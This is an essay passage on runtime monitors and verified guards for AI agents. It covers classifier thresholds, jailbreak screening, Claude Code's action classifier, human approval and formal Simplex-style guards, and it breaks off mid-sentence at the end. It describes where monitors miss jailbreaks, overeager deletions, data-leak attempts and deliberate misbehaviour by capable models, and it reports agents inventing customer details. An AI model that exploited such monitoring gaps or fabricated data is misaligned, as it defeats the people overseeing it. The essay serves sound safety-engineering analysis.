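Let p be the probability that a proposed refund is wrong, given the information the monitor has. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the refund through has an expected cost of p × M, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F ÷ (F + M)

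If a wrong payment costs £200 and a needless check costs £2 in the clerk's time and the customer's patience, the shop should send a refund to a clerk when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. Even a refund that is 98% likely to be right should go to a clerk.

To turn a monitor's score into this probability, the shop needs the base rate b, which is the share of all proposed refunds that are wrong. It also needs the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more often a wrong refund gets that score than a correct one does. By Bayes' rule, p ÷ (1 − p) equals L × b ÷ (1 − b), so the monitor should raise an alarm when

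L > (F ÷ M) × (1 − b) ÷ b

L must exceed about 1,000 if one refund in 100,000 is wrong, but only about 100 if fraudsters make wrong refunds ten times as common. The shop should then lower its alarm threshold, even though neither cost has changed.

The same formula shows how bad a violation must be, relative to a needless intervention, to justify a given threshold. A monitor like Wang and Wei's that intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below 0.9 acts on any risk above 10%, which is right if a violation is nine times as bad as a needless intervention. For simulated driving, they find that 0.3 is the practical setting, so the monitor acts only on risks above 70%. By the formula, that is right only if a needless intervention is more than twice as bad as a collision. They prefer 0.3 because it raised no false alarms, whereas at 0.5 the monitor flagged 75% of safe runs. This suggests that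 the monitor's risk estimates were too high, and that deployers should compare such estimates with real outcomes before using them in the formula.

The cheapest threshold may still allow too much harm. If the agent proposes 3,650 wrong refunds a year and the tolerable number is 100, the monitor's miss rate must not exceed 2.7% (100 ÷ 3,650), whatever the false alarms cost. The calculation also assumes that an alarm prevents the harm. If the clerk who receives it recognises only half of the wrong refunds, each correct alarm saves only half of M on average.

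### A million actions and ten unsafe ones

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are unsafe. A monitor flags 95% of the unsafe actions and 1% of the safe ones.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 a day
- Misses: 10 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 180 a year

The monitor prevents about 3,470 of the 3,650 unsafe actions a year if someone acts correctly on every alarm. But fewer than one alarm in 1,000 points to an unsafe action, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take more than 40 full-time clerks.

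The monitor would not be worth running for the shop at this setting, because false alarms would cost £20,000 a day to prevent £1,900 of wrong payments. It would pay for itself only if each unsafe action cost more than about £2,100, as it might if the agents could delete a company's records or injure someone. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 with no loss of detection. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change the clerks' workload, because almost all of it comes from alarms on safe actions.

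### Classifiers that guard deployed models

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The screening uses classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples, generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, collects the published results. Anthropic's first classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the system, based its cost estimates on the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

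The newer version adds only about 1% to the computation required. Over a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It saves computation by using a cascade, in which one monitor checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a second that needs more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. The first monitor is often a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe combined with a small classifier resisted attacks better than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The test used conversations related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

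These results strongly support screening conversations, since it now takes little compute and few honest users notice it. But the 4.4% success rate comes from a fixed set of artificial attacks, and people who keep trying will change their methods. Monitors can also work less well on new kinds of traffic. When Google built probes for Gemini, the hardest part was extending them from short inputs to long ones. Monitoring agents may also take more compute than screening conversations. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment and reports that this takes significant compute.

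Anthropic has also published figures for a monitor that checks actions. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a classifier examines risky commands before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
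|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. Adding the slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If a system took a million actions a day, 10 of them unsafe, using both stages instead of the faster one alone would reduce false alarms from 85,000 to 4,000 a day and increase missed unsafe actions from about 240 to 620 a year.

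The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Ambiguous instructions could therefore produce far more misses. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich in which some tasks had clearer instructions than others. The classifier missed 81% of 142 unsafe actions and blocked 20% of 111 safe ones. The account is second-hand and the test was deliberately difficult, so it does not give a miss rate for ordinary use. Still, a deployer whose users write vague instructions should not rely on the 17%.

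### Human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people who were asked to approve each action. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one of the usual approval prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers rejected six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

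The testers also grew less careful, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The base rate would lead one to expect this decline, because almost every prompt is harmless and a reviewer who always approves is almost always right. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People seem to review more carefully when decisions are less frequent and more substantial.

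Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers, who were not working on their own projects, may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a company's database. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The experiment is good evidence against routine approval of every action, but not against expert review of a few selected cases. The refund shop would do better to have its clerks check 20 unusual refunds a day than approve 2,000 ordinary ones.

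### From a blocked action to a safe outcome

A monitor protects people only if it receives a signal that distinguishes unsafe actions from safe ones, acts before the harm occurs, and has a fallback that is safer than the action it stops.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 2,970 simulated airline and shop conversations from τ-bench, using two small open models. In one version, the same model that ran the agent also checked each proposed action against the policy. With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, this checker stopped 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions it could have stopped, yet only 0.6% of conversations ended with the task done and no rule broken. That share stayed below 5% for both models in both settings when the policy checker was used.

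These agents rarely completed a task safely, and the share was just as low without a checker (between 0% and 2.6%) as with one. The data therefore do not support Dantas and colleagues, whose review of 38 studies lists the low share with a checker as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. The agents' most common violation was inventing information. When a simulated customer was reluctant to share personal details, one agent entered "John Doe" and a made-up postcode, and the test system accepted them.

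An audit found invented or untraceable details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. But the policy checker and the tools' own error messages intervened in at most 157 of the 345 conversations in that version, so many invented details must have passed unnoticed, and the 94.1% figure evidently excludes them. The checker assessed the text of each action and could not reliably trace where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. For the refund shop, such a program would be cheaper than a second language model and would probably catch more of these errors.

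Anthropic's action classifier has a similar gap by design. It does not receive the results of the agent's searches, which protects it from hostile text in them but means it cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Monitors have also missed deliberate misbehaviour by capable models, and a miss rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor estimate of how often that happens.

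Even a correct alarm can come too late. In the successful attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, the rules raised an alarm before the harmful step in 52% of cases, only at that step in 18%, and never in 30%. An alarm at the harmful step helps only if the monitor can block the action. Wang and Wei's monitor predicted the violation in all seven of their driving scenarios. In one scenario, at the setting with no false alarms, the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds each check took. A stricter setting gave 15 seconds' warning there, but it also flagged every safe run in a separate test.

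How much useful work a monitored agent still does depends on the fallback. Wang and Wei compared two fallbacks on household tasks. One stopped the agent, and the other warned it and let it plan again. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response to an alarm | Alarm when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
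| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65%, though one run in seven was still unsafe. The strictest stopping rule reduced them by 94%, but the agent then completed only a tenth of its tasks. For every 100 completed tasks, there were 68 unsafe runs without a monitor, 29 with warnings and 25 with the strictest stopping rule. Most of the extra safety from stopping therefore came from the agent doing less work. Wang and Wei estimated the agent's behaviour from only 30 runs per task, and a formal guarantee of accuracy would need at least 185. Other deployers should not expect the same percentages.

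A block is also more useful if the agent can find an acceptable alternative. Claude Code tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over, and if no user is available it ends the process. Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues review, generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with a set of rules from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Blocking therefore need not reduce useful work, at least where engineers can state the rules exactly.

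Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover single actions or short sequences, not whole tasks. They give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for every enforcement result they graded, mainly because each result comes from one or two studies in narrow settings. The shop should therefore repeat its trials with the monitor on, and count how many requests end both correctly and safely and how many honest customers the monitor turns away.

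## Putting a verified guard around an unverified AI

Nobody can yet prove much about the language model inside the refund agent, but the program that releases the money can be small enough to verify formally. The shop can therefore let the agent propose refunds without giving it direct access to payments. The verified program checks each proposal against fixed rules and hands any that fail to a clerk. The program and its link to the clerk act as a guard. As long as the agent has no other route to the payment system, no payment that breaks the rules goes out, whatever mistakes the agent makes.

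### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. A complex controller, which may be an AI, normally runs the machine. A backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and a decision module switches to the backup when the machine gets close to danger. In the version that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, engineers verify the backup and the decision module but not the complex controller.

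The timing is easy if the software only has to compute an answer. An untrusted program can sort the shop's orders by date, and a checker can confirm that the list is in order and still contains the same orders. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the orders again, so the final list is correct whatever the untrusted program did.

The decision module must switch to the backup while the car is still in the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can keep the car safe. Suppose an AI drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At speed v and braking rate b, the car needs a distance of v² ÷ 2b to stop, which is 40 metres here. If the module switches when the lorry is only 39 metres away, the backup can't prevent the crash.

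The decision module also works in steps. If it checks every ε seconds, the AI might accelerate at a rate a until the next check, so the AI may stay in control only if the gap is at least

vε + ½aε² + (v + aε)² ÷ 2b

With checks every 0.1 seconds and acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared, the gap must be 43.2 metres. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, it must be about 49 metres. A more cautious engineer could allow for ice, on which the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. The gap would then have to be more than 200 metres, and the backup would do most of the driving in ordinary traffic.

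Some systems must also recover by a deadline, for example before a reactor overheats. Adhikary and Dey point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't take such deadlines into account (*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, 2026).

The backup may be too complex to prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks at run time. The system always stores a complete manoeuvre that ends safely. It carries out the AI's next command only if the backup can supply a new safe manoeuvre from the resulting state. Otherwise, it carries out the stored manoeuvre. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

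### Working out the safe moves in advance

Shielding is a related method that computes, before the system runs, which actions are safe in each state. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. Without a shield, the AI would have to take unsafe actions to learn to avoid them.

Suppose a cart moves along a row of cells towards a wall and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, it can slow to 2 and stop short of the wall for now. But on the next step it can only slow to 1, so it hits the wall. A program can find all such doomed states by working backwards:

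1. It marks every state in which all possible actions cause a crash at once, such as speed 2 with no free cells.
2. It marks every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a marked state, such as speed 3 with two free cells.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark.

The shield then permits only actions that lead to unmarked states. If people or other machines can also move, an action counts as safe only if it avoids the marked states whatever they do. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) treats this as a game in which the controller needs a strategy that works whatever its surroundings do.

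In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield placed before the AI gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield placed after the AI replaces its chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Both need a simplified model of the environment that keeps everything relevant to safety. The number of states in such a model can grow exponentially with the number of objects. One cart with 100 positions and 10 speeds has 1,000 states, but ten such carts have 10³⁰.

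Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for small simulated grid worlds, including one where the agent may slip into lava. The tool computes the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and the user chooses a risk threshold for the shield. Even a low limit on the risk of each action can allow a high total risk over many actions. The tool builds its model automatically from the simulation's code. A real street or shop has no such code, so someone has to build the model and check it against reality.

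### Checking that the proof still applies

A guard's proof usually depends on a model of the world, and the real world may depart from it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method for detecting this while the system runs. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. If the tank holds at most m litres, contains x litres now, and the controller acts at least every ε seconds, the inflow f is safe when

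f ≤ (m − x) ÷ ε

Suppose the limit is 100 litres, the tank contains 99.5, and the controller acts every 2 seconds, so the highest safe inflow is 0.25 litres per second. An untrusted controller orders 1 litre per second, which would bring the level to 101.5 before the next decision. A monitor that only compares the current level with the limit would allow the order and raise its alarm only after the overflow.

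Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex generates three monitors, including a controller monitor and a model monitor. The controller monitor checks each order against the formula and replaces unsafe orders with an action already proved safe. The model monitor compares what happened with what the model predicted. Suppose a tank held 60 litres and took in 0.5 litres per second for 2 seconds. The model predicts 61 litres, so if the sensor reads 63, a valve may have failed, and the proof no longer covers what is happening.

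By then it may be too late, so the prediction monitor allows for errors in advance. If the real inflow might exceed the ordered one by up to 0.1 litres per second, the highest safe order at 99.5 litres falls from 0.25 to 0.15. This works only if engineers can put an upper limit on how far reality can differ from the model. A burst pipe that adds 5 litres per second would defeat all three monitors.

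The software derives the monitors' formulas from the safety proof, so engineers do not have to guess what to check. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on commercial robots. Together these methods resolve much of the doubt about whether the environment and the running program match the proof. People still have to decide whether "the tank must not overflow" is the right requirement.

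### One in a thousand times one in a thousand

Engineers can sometimes calculate how much a proved guard reduces the risk. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "perfect", meaning that, leaving aside hardware failures, it would never fail to shut down the reactor when needed.

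Their argument has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
3. The simple system is perfect or imperfect before the emergency begins, so its imperfection makes the complex system no more likely to fail in this particular emergency.

The third step allows the probabilities to be multiplied:

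P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is imperfect)

If the complex system fails in 1 emergency in 1,000, and the chance that the simple one is imperfect is also 1 in 1,000, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in a million.

Two systems that have only passed tests do not allow this calculation. Suppose two language models each judge a refund, and a wrong one goes out only if both approve it. Each model wrongly approves 10% of the hard cases, which make up 1% of requests, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Each therefore fails on 1 request in 1,000. But even if their errors on hard cases are independent, both fail on

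0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

requests, a hundred times the one in a million that multiplication suggests. When one model fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. The correct formula adds a term for how far the two systems find the same cases difficult (the covariance), and engineers seldom know its value.

Imperfection avoids this problem because it is a property of the whole program, not an event on one request. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and the record of similar programs, and engineers cannot measure it by testing the guard more. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If the guard fails even one test, it is certainly imperfect, and the benefit in the formula disappears until engineers replace the guard.

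The two systems can also fail for a shared reason, such as a broken sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for this, and suggest 1 in 100,000, the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. In their cautious example, the complex system fails once in 1,000 emergencies and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect:

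0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 in 100,000

With 1 in 1,000 for both, the total is 1.1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so better proofs of the guard would hardly reduce it. An Airbus A340 had this type of failure in 2005, when two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them appeared healthy although it could not send its commands to the pumps, and this mistaken assessment disabled both the fuel system and its alarm.

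Engineers are rarely certain of either probability, so a later method, which Littlewood and Rushby describe as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts, uses levels of confidence. If assessors are 95% confident that the complex system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies, and 90% confident that the chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, continues this work because assessors' doubts about the two systems are often connected.

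Suppose copies of the same guard protect a billion uses of an agent that fails once in every 1,000 uses. By the formula, the average number of harmful failures is at most 1,000. But because any fault in the guard is in every copy, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance of no harmful failures and a 1 in 1,000 chance of up to a million.

If a fraudster uses a message that always fools the agent, the agent's failure rate is 1, and the formula's limit rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A perfect guard would still stop every such attempt. The proof is therefore most valuable when the agent is under attack, because the agent's average record is then a poor guide to how often it will fail.

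### What recent guards have achieved

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a guard called FAME on a neural network that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. Engineers write a safety rule in temporal logic, and software turns it into a monitor. The rule in this test required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times with no sign that anything was wrong. The monitor flagged 29 of those failures, or 93.5%.

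Unnoticed failures fell from 31 to 2, about a 15-fold reduction. This is useful, but far short of the 1,000-fold reduction that a guard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection could provide. With so few failures in the sample, the true reduction could be as small as fivefold. There were no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Yang and Wang measured only detection, not whether a fallback could then have stopped the car in time.

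Both misses happened because the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as another kind of object, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover wrong labels. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But to check that rule, the monitor would have to know that the object was a pedestrian. The simulator has that information, whereas a car on the road would need another sensor or another AI to supply it. Without it, the monitor could not detect a violation, even if the rule had been correctly translated into a program.

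A system can also be verified while it runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses barrier functions, which assign a number to every state of a machine. The number is negative for unsafe states and zero or more for permitted starting states, and the controller must never let it fall from positive to negative. A function that meets these conditions everywhere is a certificate of safety. Developers often train a neural network to serve as this function and must then verify the network.

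For a satellite approaching another satellite, an existing tool verified one small certificate in 50 seconds but had not finished verifying a larger one after two hours. Henzinger and colleagues instead verify only the part of the certificate that covers states the satellite could soon reach, and repeat this every 0.1 seconds. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when they covered the next 20 seconds.

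With one faulty certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead leaves more time to recover but covers more places the satellite will never go, so some of the extra alarms are probably needless. If the fallback needs h seconds and the monitor checks every ε seconds, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds to allow for the time the check takes and the wait for the next result. The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, so a deployer needs to know the longest checking time as well as the average. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the fallback may still act too late near the edge of the safe region.

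*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) contains a more complete proof and presents a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal, and sorts the situation into one of four risk levels.

| Assessed risk | Monitor's action |
|---|---|
| Safe | Let the robot continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
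| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, a language in which the same definitions can be run as a program and reasoned about in a proof. The proofs show that, for every combination of readings and settings, the robot continues unrestricted only when the assessed risk is "safe", and the monitor never chooses a stricter action than its policy requires.

The proofs also hold if someone sets the stopping distance to one centimetre. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, they can close a gap of up to 1.3 metres before the arm stops. Someone has to calculate the stopping distance outside the proof, and a sensor has to measure the actual gap correctly. Rashid ran the monitor on seven written scenarios, not on a physical robot. The result is good evidence that the decision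 program is correct, but not yet that a workplace using it would be safe.

### The case for "safe use of AI"

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that designs like these should be the main way to make AI dependable. They contrast "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", where engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and build a safe system around it.

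Bloomfield and Rushby's main reason is that engineers can assure conventional software because they know how it works, whereas nobody knows how a large neural network works. Further training suppresses harmful outputs only imperfectly, since the model has a huge number of defects, each rare. People can also list and measure the hazards of a system built for a particular purpose, but not those of a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to examine the deployed system, not only the model, and to require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly for high-risk uses.

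In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to vehicles and robots that contain large language or vision models. They argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the whole machine is safe, because information can be lost between the sensors, the model and the controls. Their design uses a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller.

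The argument is convincing for a machine with a narrow purpose and measurable hazards. But Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they urge people to stop trying to make AI models pursue what people intend (alignment). In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, making the AI fail a tenth as often reduces the limit on joint failures as much as making the guard a tenth as likely to be imperfect. A better model also triggers the fallback less often, so the refund shop needs fewer clerks. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call improvements to the model welcome and necessary, though insufficient. The sensible course for a deployer is to buy the more reliable model and still ensure that it cannot bypass the guard.

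### When a small guard is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose agents built on language models, whose correct behaviour is difficult to specify or check. A proved guard can enforce the rules about payment methods and stop any refund above £50. It cannot determine whether a customer has worn a coat, so it lets through every wrong £40 refund the agent proposes. It also does not act when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because no payment takes place. In such cases the guard limits the size of the harm, and the shop needs to test the agent to find out how often harm occurs.

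A limit on size is still valuable when people can identify the few actions that do serious damage, such as large transfers or the deletion of records. It helps much less when the harm is in the text itself. A guard that blocks instructions for making a weapon has to interpret the reply, and no short formula defines which replies are dangerous. More capable models make this harder because they can find more ways to cause harm that no written rule forbids. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in October 2025 that human-level general AI was remote, but neither the case for guards nor this weakness depends on that forecast.

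Some guards need AI to detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI checkers if they differ from the main system and are demonstrably more reliable. But nobody can credibly claim that such a checker is perfect, and it may fail on the same cases as the main system. The deployer therefore has to test the two together as one system. Showing with 95% confidence that their combined failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

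Engineers can sometimes design the guard to check something simpler than the AI's task. A car that brakes for any solid object radar detects in its path does not have to distinguish a pedestrian from a statue, although it will also brake for some harmless objects. Producing a delivery schedule may require AI, but an ordinary program can check that no van is due in two places at once. This is usually a better use of effort than adding a second model, because people can inspect the simpler check and prove it correct.

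The design also needs a safe state to fall back on, such as shutdown for a reactor. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Littlewood and Rushby note that an alarm on an aircraft turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so something else must take over. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore a sign that part of the electronics had failed. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast in a series of stalls, and the automatic reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the incident.

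Where a needless intervention is this dangerous, the guard must avoid false alarms as reliably as it avoids misses. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection may be acceptable for misses, but that dangerous false alarms could require a chance of 1 in a million unless tests show that such alarms are rare. For Flight 903, they conclude that a monitor of this kind was probably the wrong design and that the aircraft needed more redundancy.

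A fallback must also be available whenever the guard might block the AI. A refund blocked after the shop's clerks leave at six can wait until morning with little harm, but a patient with chest pain needs a nurse right away, so blocking an AI's medical advice is safe only if enough nurses are on duty at every hour the system runs. If the deployer cannot provide that staffing, it should restrict the system to the hours and cases it can cover, or require the AI to meet the tolerable rate of harm without the guard.

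## Working through the decision for three systems

No method described so far is enough by itself. Dantas and colleagues found no way of controlling language-model agents that is sound and complete, works on large systems, captures what people mean and leaves the agent useful. A deployer therefore has to combine methods, and the right mix depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

| Question | How the answer changes the evidence |
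|---|---|
| Can people state the unsafe outcome exactly? | If they can, engineers can try to prove that it never happens. Otherwise they can prove limits on the actions around it and must test the rest. |
| Is the harm reversible? | If it is, the deployer can start on weaker evidence and learn from mistakes. If not, the evidence has to come before use. |
| Is there a fallback, and time to use it? | Without both, an alarm prevents nothing, and the system must meet the tolerable rate of harm unaided. |
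| How often do people use the system, and how often does it change? | Heavy use lowers the failure rate that is tolerable per use, but supplies data quickly. Frequent updates make those data out of date. |
| Is anyone trying to defeat it? | If so, the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide, and limits that hold for every input are worth more. |

The worst combination is harm that is irreversible, that nobody can specify exactly, and that an attacker is trying to cause. Without an exact specification, developers cannot prove that the system avoids the harm. Their tests do not resemble the attack, and they cannot undo the harm if they make a mistake.

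### A collision-avoidance network: refuse it alone, deploy it with corrections

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre. They choose the manoeuvre by looking up scores in a large table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced table needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

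Most of the answers favour proof. The unsafe outcome is a near mid-air collision, defined exactly as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The harm is irreversible. Pilots and air traffic controllers are a fallback, but they have little time to act because the system is most active in the last minute before a collision. The system is rarely updated, and few people have a reason to attack it.

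The proof also has to cover the behavior that matters for safety. The 186 aircraft problems in the verification competition come from ten properties. Ladner and colleagues apply four of them to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network. Each property covers one piece of advice, such as ordering a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy that property and still steer the aircraft into a collision over the next minute.

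Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether an aircraft following the network's advice could have got there from outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the network. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly and the intruder flew in a straight line. The search found a collision that also happened without the rounding, usually within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back.

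Random simulation was much worse at finding these flights. About 17 collisions occurred in 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. When the altitudes converged, most batches of 1.5 million contained none. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded version safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners cruise. They found a collision in the original version at 964 feet per second.

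These networks should therefore not be approved to work alone. Christensen and colleagues describe a better design, called a safety net. They ran new networks on every point of a grid of possible situations and recorded each error in a correction table, which the system checks before using the network. The networks were right at 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. With their corrections, the two systems occupy about 5 and 234 megabytes, and they match the original table at every grid point. A worse network would need more corrections, but the corrected system would be just as accurate.

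This leaves some gaps. Between grid points, the system uses the answer for the nearest point, which may be wrong. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and a full version would have about 10,000 times as many situations. Most importantly, agreement with the table does not show that the table is safe, so engineers still need to check whole flights. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a safety proof that covers whole flights for two simplified systems.

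A proof about the network does not correct errors in the measurements it receives. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that altitude reports arrive rounded and that estimates of another aircraft's direction contain errors that persist over time. ACAS X allows for these errors by weighing several possible positions according to their probability. Simulation and flight trials are needed to check whether this allowance is enough. The developers of the version for airliners flew 279 scripted encounters, and a later nine-month trial across the United States showed that the alerts and the tracking still needed changes.

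The usual measure of success is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS, the system airliners already carry, lowers the risk by a factor of about 8 when only one of the aircraft has it. But the ratio doesn't show how many near collisions the system causes. Suppose 1,000 near collisions would happen without a system, and a new system prevents 880 of them but causes 5 others. The total falls to 125, an improvement by a factor of 8, but the people in those five encounters would have been safer without the system. The deployment threshold should therefore include a separate limit on the near collisions a system causes.

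The decision is to deploy the network with its correction table, restricted to the speeds and encounters that the evidence covers, once it meets these conditions:

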